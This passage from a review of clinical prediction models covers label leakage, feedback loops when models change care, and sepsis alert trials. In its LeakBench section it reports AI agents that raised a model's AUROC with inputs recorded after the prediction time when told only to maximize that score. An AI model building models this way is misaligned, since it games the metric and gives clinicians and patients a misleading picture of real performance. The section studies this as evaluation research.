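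Suppose that, for the surgical patient, the reviewers answer no for 10:00 and yes for 10:30. An alert at 09:00 would then count as a forecast, and one at 10:35 as recognition, five minutes before the culture order. For an alert at 10:20, the reviews would not show whether the change was recognizable yet. Creating this reference would take a lot of expert time, since experts must read many partial records, including those of patients who never develop sepsis. Clinicians would also still influence it, because the record up to 10:30 includes vital signs that a worried nurse decided to take.

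## Information recorded after the moment of prediction

When a hospital runs ESM v2 on live data, the model can use only what the record already contains. But a researcher who builds a model from archived records has data from each patient's whole stay, including how it ended. If the model's inputs include anything recorded after the prediction time, it can score better in the study than it could on a ward.

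### How later information gets into a dataset

Archives often store one value for the whole stay, or a time that is not the time at which staff could see the information.

| Input | Why it looks usable | When staff could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | It belongs to this admission | Coders finalize it after discharge |
| "Present on admission" flag | It describes the patient on arrival | Coders add it after assigning the code |
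| Length of stay, total days with a catheter | One number per patient | When the stay or the catheter use ends |
| Last or most abnormal laboratory value of the stay | One number per patient | When the stay ends |
| Start time of a billed procedure | It has a time | When staff register the bill, sometimes at discharge |

Of these, the flag is the most likely to mislead, because it seems to show which codes a model could safely use at admission. Coders add it only after they have assigned the codes, according to US government instructions quoted by Ramadan and colleagues.

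A dataset that files a laboratory result under the time of the blood draw makes it available too early, as with the surgical patient's blood culture. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) estimates intensive care patients' laboratory values hour by hour. Its models ignore all such results from the current hour and the hour before, because they may not have reached the bedside yet. Notes have the same problem, since staff may write up a morning assessment at the end of the day, when they know what happened in between.

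The choice of patients can also leak information. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model for heart patients whose developers use discharge codes to select the patients, so nobody can tell on the first day of a stay which patients the model applies to. Excluding patients who later died causes a similar problem.

Testing the model on new patients from the same archive won't reveal the leak, because their records contain it too. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, objected to leakage in a model of new hypertension that its developers had tested on the following year's data. Silent mode is a better test because information from after the prediction doesn't exist yet when the model runs. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, describe how a silent trial at Duke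 University exposed label leakage in a model for sepsis in children.

### Predicting death from the discharge diagnosis

To measure how much diagnosis codes can reveal about the outcome, Ramadan and colleagues trained three standard models to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same stay. They used MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

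The codes most strongly associated with death included cardiac arrest, a palliative care encounter and brain death, which is almost a record of the death itself. One model also gave weight to superficial injury of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable. But their measure does not show whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk, and deeply sedated patients can also injure their eyes, so the code could equally indicate higher risk.

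They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same stay (not only death), 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay, although MIMIC's documentation warns against it. The count does not show how much each of the 37 models gained from the codes. A code for diabetes often carries over from earlier visits, so a model that used only such codes may have gained little.

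### A leak at admission can be a valid input later

*Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Zhang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) includes twelve reports of models meant for use at admission or when staff insert the catheter. Ten of them used values that nobody could know at that point, such as the total number of days with a catheter. In one study of stroke patients, the figure was 21 days for infected patients and 7 for the others. Long catheter use raises the risk of infection, but an infection can also prolong the hospital stay.

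Another model in the review uses almost the same input legitimately, because it makes a new prediction every day from the number of days so far. Its best AUROC was 0.79 in development and 0.76 at another hospital, whereas nine of the 13 reports had development AUROCs above 0.80. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could the small size of many of the studies. The study with the highest AUROC, 0.993, had only 32 infections.

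*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* proposes that developers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions instead of applying a single rule about time. It uses real clinical models to illustrate both appropriate and inappropriate leakage. The two kinds of catheter model show why a single rule is not enough, because they differ in cadence, or how often they predict. The number of days the catheter has been in place is uninformative at insertion, but it is available and useful on day 10.

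### Inputs that define the diagnosis

A model's measured performance can also be too high when every input was available at the time of prediction. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies and found no use of later information, mainly because most of the datasets recorded each patient only once. But doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease from blood creatinine, the filtration rate and albumin in the urine, and the reviewers counted 15 studies that gave their models at least one input that is part of the disease's definition.

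Hossain and colleagues scored each study as

L = 2D + P + 2T.

D is 1 if the inputs include a test that defines the disease. P runs from 0 to 2 and reflects how closely other inputs, such as blood urea, follow those tests. T is 1 if an input dates from after the outcome. The 14 studies that scored 3 or more averaged 95.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the other five.

They also ran an experiment with three sets of inputs: a clean set, one with inputs closely related to the diagnostic tests ("proxy" leakage), and one with the diagnostic tests themselves ("direct" leakage). These are the accuracies:

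| Model | Clean | Proxy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The gains are in the expected direction but small. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 patients. If so, AdaBoost's rise from 92.5% to 100% would mean six more patients classified correctly.

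The experiment also suggests that leakage does not explain the whole 15-point gap between the two groups of studies, since direct leakage added at most 7.5 points. Differences in the data are a better explanation for much of the gap. Eight of the 14 high-scoring studies used the same public collection of 400 patients, and none of the five lower-scoring studies did. If that collection is easy to classify, studies that used it would report high accuracy with or without leakage.

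The score also treats creatinine as a leak when researchers measured it before the disease developed, as they did in some of the reviewed studies. Creatinine that is already rising at that point may be a good early warning. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) more usefully distinguishes classification from early prediction. A model that uses kidney tests to classify patients who already have the disease can be a valid classifier, but its high AUROC is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

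### Plans written in the notes

Clinical notes can reveal an outcome before it happens. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, tried to predict which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. This happened after 438 of the 1,956 operations. Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", which filtering by timestamp does not remove.

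The researchers first trained a language model on the unaltered notes. They used SHAP, the method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find the words that most influenced the model's predictions. If an influential word was also on a list of discharge terms, such as "dc" or "tomorrow", they masked it in the training notes and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged.

Masking did not consistently improve the AUROC. The retrained model relied less on the listed words and gave more cautious predictions, but it found fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Cho and colleagues also report better calibration. They acknowledge that a model may infer a masked word from its context.

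*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, gives figures for models that combine notes with other data. Before the SHAP-guided masking, the best basic model identified 82% of next-day discharges. Afterward, three of the four models identified none and the fourth identified 9%. The best model's average squared error fell from 0.09 to 0.02, but this is weak evidence that masking improved calibration, because the discharge rates also differed. The reported results imply that about 22% of patients in the first comparison went home the next day, and only 4% in the second. Giving every patient the average risk would produce an error of 0.17 in the first group and 0.04 in the second.

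The rule for choosing notes may have introduced a leak of its own. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onward, which could leave in notes from several days after surgery. A note written two days after surgery shows that the patient did not go home the day after surgery. The later paper says that it used only notes from the day of surgery, and if that applied to every patient, this leak did not occur.

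A surgeon's plan to send a patient home exists when the model runs, so it is not future information. It would be a sensible input for a manager estimating tomorrow's free beds, but the surgeon already knows it. Cho and colleagues accept that some of the language they masked may reflect legitimate planning, and that their method cannot distinguish such planning from future information.

### AI agents that build clinical models

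A human developer may notice that length of stay is a strange input for a prediction made at admission. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code to reach a goal, avoid such inputs. Every task is to predict death in hospital.

The first dataset is artificial. The researchers generated complications, procedures and length of stay from the outcome, so they know which inputs leak it. The second is MIMIC-IV, with predictions made 24 hours after admission. The third has 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, with predictions made at admission.

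The main measure of the leaking inputs' effect is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average PPV as the alert threshold falls and sensitivity rises. Random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of patients with the outcome. In a separate study of hospital deaths by the same group, adding all the leaking inputs raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. Bao and colleagues tuned the artificial data to reproduce that rise, so a similar increase in those data is not independent evidence. The MIMIC data do provide independent evidence. In MIMIC, leaking inputs raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07, so someone who checked only the AUROC could easily miss the problem.

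In September 2026 the researchers gave two agents, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, the artificial task under two sets of instructions. When told only to maximize the AUROC, each agent used leaking inputs in all 10 of its runs (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%). When also told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, neither agent used them in any of its 10 runs (95% confidence interval 0% to 31% for each agent).

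The first instruction did not say when the model would make its predictions, so the agents broke no stated rule. The error also does not require a language model. A simple procedure that adds whichever input most improves the score chose all three leaking inputs in every run, and it did the same when the goal was the AUPRC. Bao and colleagues therefore describe these results as a fault in the stated objective and do not attribute intent to the agents.

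Older models were less reliable even with the explicit rule. In August 2026, agents based on DeepSeek V3 leaked in 9 of 10 runs, and agents based on GPT-4o leaked in 4 of 10. The researchers no longer have the full logs of those runs, and the software changed between the two months, so the improvement may not come from the models alone.

Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak under either instruction. It found that the later inputs raised the AUROC, then excluded them because they would not be available at admission. This shows that an agent can exclude such inputs without being told to, but there were only three runs under each instruction, and the model worked through a chat interface with different tools.

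### Tracing each input to its source

LeakBench detects leaks by tracing each input's *provenance*, the original data from which an agent calculated it. Every original column has an availability A, which is 1 if the information existed by the prediction time and 0 if it did not. An input calculated from several columns gets the lowest of their values:

A(new) = min(A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ).

Suppose an agent combines age with total length of stay and calls the result "composite risk". Age has an availability of 1 and length of stay has an availability of 0, so the combined input gets 0 and fails. An input with no stated source also fails.

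The provenance check works better than a list of forbidden names. The list caught the leak in 10 of 10 runs, but in none after Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay. The provenance check still caught it every time. A program that only removed the rejected inputs and retrained the model was enough to fix the leak.

The check can fail if an agent misstates where an input came from. It can also miss leaks in data preparation, such as scaling each value by an average that includes later patients. It does not examine whether the label is correct or correctly dated.

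Independent experts have not yet confirmed LeakBench's decisions about which columns are available at the moment of prediction. In the Chinese data, for example, the benchmark accepts any diagnosis that the record marks as present on admission. If Chinese coders add that mark as late as US coders do, even the benchmark's "clean" models may use information recorded after the moment of prediction.

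### What a timing check leaves in place

The surgical patient's 11:00 culture order would pass even a perfect provenance check, although the order reflects her doctor's suspicion. LeakBench's MIMIC task likewise allows laboratory values from the first 24 hours, and which values exist depends on which tests doctors ordered.

The intensive care model that excludes the last two hours of blood results has the same limitation. Its developers trained each version only on hours when staff had taken a sample and measured the value to be estimated. This procedure uses no future information, but the model is meant to provide estimates continuously, and its accuracy may differ in hours when nobody saw a reason to test.

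## Theory and simulation of models that change the care they learned from

A model that relies on culture orders can pass every timing check and still lose its best input once a hospital starts using it. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, doctors ordered a culture for 40 of the 50 patients who would develop sepsis and for 95 of the other 950. They did so on their own initiative, because no software would alert them to possible sepsis. Once a model does, some doctors may wait for the alert before ordering a culture.

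### When orders wait for the alert

Suppose that half of all orders now wait, whether or not the patient will develop sepsis. When the model runs, the record contains an order for 20 of the 50 patients and for about 48 of the other 950. If w is the share of orders that wait, the AUROC of the order is

0.5 + 0.35 × (1 − w).

| Orders that wait | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | PPV | Actual risk without an order |
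|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 0.85 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Half | 40% | 95% | 0.68 | 30% | 3.2% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | – | 5.0% |

The PPV is the same in the first two rows, so a hospital that tracked only PPV would not notice that the number of missed patients had risen from 10 to 30. The model would also still give every patient without an order a risk of 1.2%. If the model's alerts depend on orders and clinicians wait for an alert before ordering, some orders may never be placed unless another input, such as the pulse, raises the score.

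The result depends on which orders doctors hold back. If they hold back only half of the 95 orders for patients who turn out not to have sepsis, the AUROC rises to 0.88. If they order exactly as before and treat the alert as a second opinion, nothing changes. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes more generally that clinicians may modify a model's recommendation, or intend a treatment that never happens, so the same model and threshold can lead to different outcomes in different hospitals.

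### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

Computer scientists study this kind of feedback under the name *performative prediction*, an area that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, according to the overview *Performative Prediction* (2023). Ordinary training treats the population of patients as fixed. Here the population D(f) depends on the model f that the hospital is using, so the average loss becomes

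R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from D(f).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the patients it has influenced produces the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the patients it would influence.

Neither definition includes patients' health. A model that predicts a death and helps cause it has a low loss. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore not evidence that a model helps anyone.

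### An alert prompts a test, and the test raises the score

Suppose that the ward's model uses both the pulse and the culture order, and that the two are independent among patients with sepsis and among patients without it. The hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 2%, and a protocol requires nurses to take a blood culture after every alert.

About 263 patients on the ward have a raised pulse and no culture order from a doctor. Only 6 of them will develop sepsis, so a patient in this group has a risk of 2.3%, which triggers an alert. The nurse then takes a culture. When the model next runs, the record contains a culture order, and the predicted risk rises to 46%, although the patient's condition has not changed.

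This loop needs no retraining and can finish within an hour. The model learned how much weight to give an order from orders that doctors placed out of suspicion, and it gives the same weight to orders prompted by an alert. Retraining would correct the 46%, because every patient with a raised pulse now has an order, so the order adds no information beyond the pulse. But retraining would also lose the information in the orders doctors placed out of suspicion, because the record doesn't distinguish them from prompted orders. The model could keep that information if the software marked the orders that followed an alert and excluded them from the model's inputs.

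### An alert prompts the orders that define the label

Alerts can also prompt the culture and antibiotic orders that Sepsis-3 requires, as the ESM v2 alerts may have done. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 14 of whom have sepsis, and ten of the others have failing organs for a different reason. If the alerts lead doctors to culture and treat those ten patients, the ten also meet the definition. The PPV rises from 14% to 24%, although the patients' illnesses have not changed. A model retrained on these records learns to classify such patients as having sepsis, and flags more of them. This feedback loop is weaker if doctors stop the antibiotics after one dose, because the definition requires at least two.

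Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a harsher version, in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. They used 31,269 intensive care stays from Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the outcome to death with a probability that represented the doctor's trust in the model. The researchers then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

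The simulation started with a threshold that flagged 20% of survivors, and reset it after every update to keep that false-positive rate on the training and update data. On unaltered test patients, the rate still kept rising when doctors trusted the model fully. The AUROC barely changed, because the model ranked patients in much the same order. But the threshold had moved down the ranking to flag healthier patients, because the altered records counted many of the model's false alarms as correct.

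The false-positive rate rose fastest when developers updated the model using only the newest batch of patients each time, and slowest when the data included the original training patients. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier work had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record software. Adam and colleagues also found that skeptical doctors reduced the damage considerably.

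In the simulation, alerts can cause deaths but never prevent them, and the result depends on this assumption. Full trust in an alert is implausible when the response is to withhold treatment from a patient who might live. It is much more plausible when the response is to order a culture, which is inexpensive and can change a sepsis label without harming the patient.

A fixed rule can produce the same loop even if no one trusts the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure and a predicted 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with a chance of at least 10%. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, and the death enters the data for the next version of the model.

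### Treatment prevents the outcome

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the opposite loop in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). If an alert leads to treatment that works, the predicted outcome doesn't happen, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. The model therefore seems to deteriorate faster when the model and the treatment are better.

Retraining can make matters worse. For example, a hospital might treat anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 30%. In one group of patients with the same vital signs, 40% would die under usual care and 20% would die with prompt treatment.

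| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Response | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Treatment | 20% |
| Retrained once | 20% | None | 40% |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Treatment | 20% |

Each version accurately predicts outcomes for patients treated under the previous version, but not for patients whose care it guides. After one retraining, the model predicts fairly low risk for these very sick patients.

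Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyze the case where doctors respond gradually instead of at a threshold. They assume that each version meets new patients from the same population, that a higher score always brings more treatment, that treatment lowers the risk, and that developers train only on the latest round. They also assume that every version fits its data perfectly, so the errors come from the feedback alone. For a patient with given characteristics, each prediction then depends only on the one before it:

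ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ),

where ρₑ is the prediction of version e and h is a decreasing function, because a higher score brings more treatment and so fewer deaths. Exactly one value z satisfies z = h(z).

If doctors respond weakly, the predictions approach z. For example, suppose treatment reduces the 40% risk in proportion to the score, so that h(ρ) = 0.4 × (1 − ρ). Successive versions predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and settle at about 29%. If doctors respond so strongly that the slope of h at z is −1 or steeper, the predictions eventually alternate between two values, as they do in the table.

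Even the settled prediction is easy to misread. A score of 29% is accurate because patients who receive it get just enough treatment for 29% of them to die, but a doctor who mistakes it for their risk without treatment may decide they need less care. Liley and colleagues also prove by counterexample that the settled model may prevent fewer bad outcomes than is possible with the same resources, and that a better fitting method can appear to perform worse than the one it replaces.

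Retraining is harmless in their framework if nobody acts on the score, for example when a surgeon uses it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise, the simplest protection is a *hold-out set*, a random group of patients for whom the hospital computes no score. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence, but these patients miss any benefit from the model.

Lenert and colleagues proposed modeling the outcome and the treatments together. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019) that adding treatments to an ordinary regression is not enough. Doctors treat patients in response to changes in their condition, so the reasons for giving a drug can easily distort a regression's estimate of its effect. A model that prompts treatment should estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, which requires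 causal inference methods.

For sepsis, the two label loops push the recorded rate in opposite directions. Alerts can add recorded cases by prompting cultures and antibiotics, and can prevent real cases by speeding up treatment. Wong and colleagues cited a stable sepsis rate after deployment in defense of their ESM v2 results, but the rate could in principle stay stable because the two effects partly offset each other.

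### Simulated hospitals that retrain their models

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated these interactions using the records of 130,000 patients from Boston and New York. In their simulation of retraining, they varied the share of correct alerts that prevented a death from 0% to 75%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly cleared would die because staff paid them less attention. After each update, they reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

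When only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, retraining once lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. In the version published in 2023, specificity fell by between 9% and 39% of its original value after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

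The effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and neglect probably explains much of it. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, the original model correctly flags 90 of them and correctly clears about 396 survivors. Preventing 5% of the flagged deaths removes four or five. Neglect adds about four deaths, all among patients who looked safe. To catch 90% of deaths, the retrained model has to flag some of those patients, along with many similar survivors. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but the figures above include neglect.

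In their other simulations, a hospital first uses a model that warns of acute kidney injury, then trains a new model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury sometimes prevents a death, so the records again contain very sick patients who survived. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When the simulation assumed that half of the correct kidney alerts worked, 185 of those patients survived instead. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. One team's kidney model could therefore weaken another team's mortality model, even if the second team had never used a mortality model before.

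When both models ran at once, acting on one prediction changed the patient and made the other outdated. With staff acting on 75% of correct predictions, the share of predictions that were both still valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. These declines follow largely from the simulation's strict assumption that any change in care invalidates the other model's prediction, whereas a change of antibiotic, for example, may hardly alter a patient's risk of kidney injury.

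Vaid and colleagues tried removing the patients whose care the model had changed, and tried flagging them in the new model's data. Neither method fully restored performance. Both require a record of which predictions staff acted on, and the researchers urge hospitals to start keeping one. Never retraining is also unsafe, because patients, treatments and record systems change for reasons other than the model.

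### When a higher AUROC means harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can do damage without any retraining. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it uses tumor growth to predict six-month survival and stops treating those with a poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped most.

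Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast tumors survive for six months, and tumor growth rate predicts survival with an AUROC of 0.60. When the hospital stops treating fast tumors, only 20 of those patients survive, so 20 more die than before. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

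The reverse can happen when a hospital uses a model to direct treatment to high-risk patients. If 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would die untreated, the AUROC is 0.70. If treating the high-risk group halves its deaths, the AUROC falls to 0.60. A committee that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it even though its use had prevented 20 deaths.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in each situation:

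| Whom the model selects for treatment | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model sorts patients into only two groups, that the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Hospitals rarely meet the second condition, because doctors already treat some patients and not others. The table is therefore poorly suited to judging a sepsis alert, but it does show that the AUROC alone is not enough to determine whether a model helps or harms patients.

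They also prove that, under similar assumptions, a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. If 40% of the high-risk group died before deployment and 40% still die, either their treatment has not changed or the change made no difference. Hospitals usually take stable calibration as a sign that a model is working well.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a beneficial model might explain a low AUROC such as the 0.63 that ESM v1 had at Michigan. That seems unlikely in this case. The alerts there could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of patients with sepsis, and starting antibiotics sooner does not remove a patient from a label that partly depends on antibiotics.

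### Measuring a model that influences its patients

A hospital needs untreated patients to measure how well its model predicts untreated risk. If staff treat everyone who scores above a threshold, no untreated patients have high scores. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains that the usual correction, which gives more weight to untreated patients who were likely to be treated, cannot work in that case. A randomized trial of the treatment solves the problem, because its control group includes patients at every level of risk.

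Using only the control group wastes the other patients' data, but averaging the AUROCs of the two groups gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues derive the error:

true AUROC − estimated AUROC = αδ − βσ.

Here δ is the model's true advantage over chance, σ is the covariance between the patients' ranks and the effect of treatment on their risk, and α and β depend on how common the outcome is and how many patients get treatment. If treatment mainly helps the patients the model ranks highest, σ is negative and the estimate tends to be too low. Averaging can therefore favor a worse model over one that identifies the patients who benefit most.

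Their solution estimates each treated patient's risk without treatment and the effect of treatment, then reweights the treated group to resemble patients who would or would not have had the outcome if left untreated. It identified the better of competing models more consistently than an analysis of the control group alone. The method depends on estimating both quantities well, which small trials may not allow.

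Other recent work tries to detect the feedback. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) introduces an intervention test for whether predictions change outcomes. The test is designed to be used once, but an appendix describes how to repeat it for monitoring, which makes sense because doctors' trust in a model can change. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above a treatment threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be similar. This comparison normally assumes that treating one patient does not affect another. A model that keeps learning breaks that assumption, because one patient's outcome changes the next patient's score. The paper therefore adapts the design and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular risk model.

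Care-process signals also complicate hold-out sets and trials that randomize individual patients. A doctor used to alerts may delay a culture order for a patient whose alerts are switched off, so even the control patients' records no longer show what the doctor would have done without the model. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing caregivers instead, giving only some of them access to the model. This keeps the control group's orders closer to ordinary practice, provided the doctors without access do not already rely on the alerts.

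## Deployed warning systems and randomized trials

An alert can improve care only if it reaches someone who is not already dealing with the problem. At Michigan, ESM v1 gave a high score to 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic said in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have caught these patients if the hospital had used it in real time. But *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* also reported 6,971 hospitalizations with a high score, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of the 183. Past records cannot show how much sooner those patients would have received antibiotics if staff had been alerted.

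### ESM v1 in two emergency departments

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied live alerts at two county hospitals in Houston during 2023. The data cover 145,885 emergency visits and any hospital stays that followed. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 of these encounters, with onset dated by the rise in the SOFA score.

| Which alerts count as correct | Sepsis cases with a correct alert | Sensitivity | PPV |
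|---|---|---|---|
| Those followed by sepsis within six hours | 550 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Those in any encounter with sepsis | 2,253 | 41.5% | 31.4% |

The 14.7% figure overstates the sensitivity because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but not within the six-hour window. With all 5,433 cases in the denominator, the sensitivity is 10%.

Among the 2,253 patients with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after onset, so the median lead time was zero. Some of the delay may have come from how the hospitals displayed the alert, which appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

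The researchers did not compare the times of the alerts with the times of antibiotics or cultures, so "half after onset" does not mean "half after treatment began". The 3,180 patients with sepsis who never had an alert are better evidence about treatment. The study's definition of sepsis required orders for a blood culture and antibiotics, so clinicians must have begun to act on these patients, 59% of the cases, without any prompting from the software. As in the other Sepsis-3 studies, untreated patients do not count as cases, although an alert could help them most.

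Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that the live alerts may have encouraged doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and that those orders may have affected the model's score and the timing of alerts. Their data can't show how often this happened.

STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that ESM v1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model. Ignored alerts are unlikely to change how staff order tests, so the feedback loops described earlier may have been weak in such hospitals.

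STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents showing that Epic was redesigning the model to rely less on antibiotic orders, adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and advising hospitals to train the model on their own data. Because ESM v2 included all these changes, its better results can't be credited specifically to the reduced reliance on antibiotic orders.

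### Whether alerts speed up antibiotics

Even a late alert can help if it makes staff act faster on a suspicion they already have. MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system, reports that emergency patients whose clinicians had access to Epic's warnings received antibiotics sooner than patients under usual care. They also spent more days alive and out of the hospital on average, a measure that improves if more patients survive or go home earlier. This result is compatible with the finding that ESM v1 ranked Michigan patients no better than chance before treatment, because a doctor who has ordered a culture and is waiting for results may give antibiotics at once when an alert appears.

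A cluster-randomized trial at one center in Thailand found a similar effect with a different machine-learning alert. (Cluster-randomized trials assign whole groups, such as wards, instead of individual patients.) *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the difference had narrowed from 8.3 percentage points to 5.5, so some of the patients who received antibiotics sooner because of the alert would have received them within three hours anyway.

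Only three of the eleven studies in the review measured care or patient outcomes in addition to accuracy. One of the three concerned TREWS, the best-known alternative to the Epic model.

### TREWS and the speed of response

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins. In two years of data from five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, a far better response than ESM v1 received, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At clinicians' request, the hospital where clinicians were interviewed used a version that sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Waiting for this sign probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it also gave clinicians more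 time to notice the problem before the alert.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes at the five hospitals, where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before their first antibiotic. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in the hospital than those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' condition and severity of illness.

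Both groups in this comparison had an alert, but they differed in how quickly somebody responded, which the researchers did not assign at random. A doctor who is already at the bedside with a lactate result will confirm an alert quickly and would have treated the patient quickly even without it. A slow response may mean that the department was overcrowded or the symptoms were unusual, and either could also worsen the outcome. Emergency doctors were more likely than others to respond to alerts, so the two groups may also have differed in where patients received care. An alert that comes before antibiotics may still come well after the first culture or lactate order.

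Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed that such a comparison can show an apparent benefit even when alerts are random. Using past emergency visits at two health systems, they replaced TREWS alerts with coin flips. They flipped a coin repeatedly for each patient from triage onward and recorded an imaginary alert at the first head. They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 into an "early response" group, and everyone else into a "late response" group. As in the TREWS study, they kept only patients with sepsis whose antibiotics came after the alert.

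| | San Diego, early | San Diego, late | Atlanta, early | Atlanta, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
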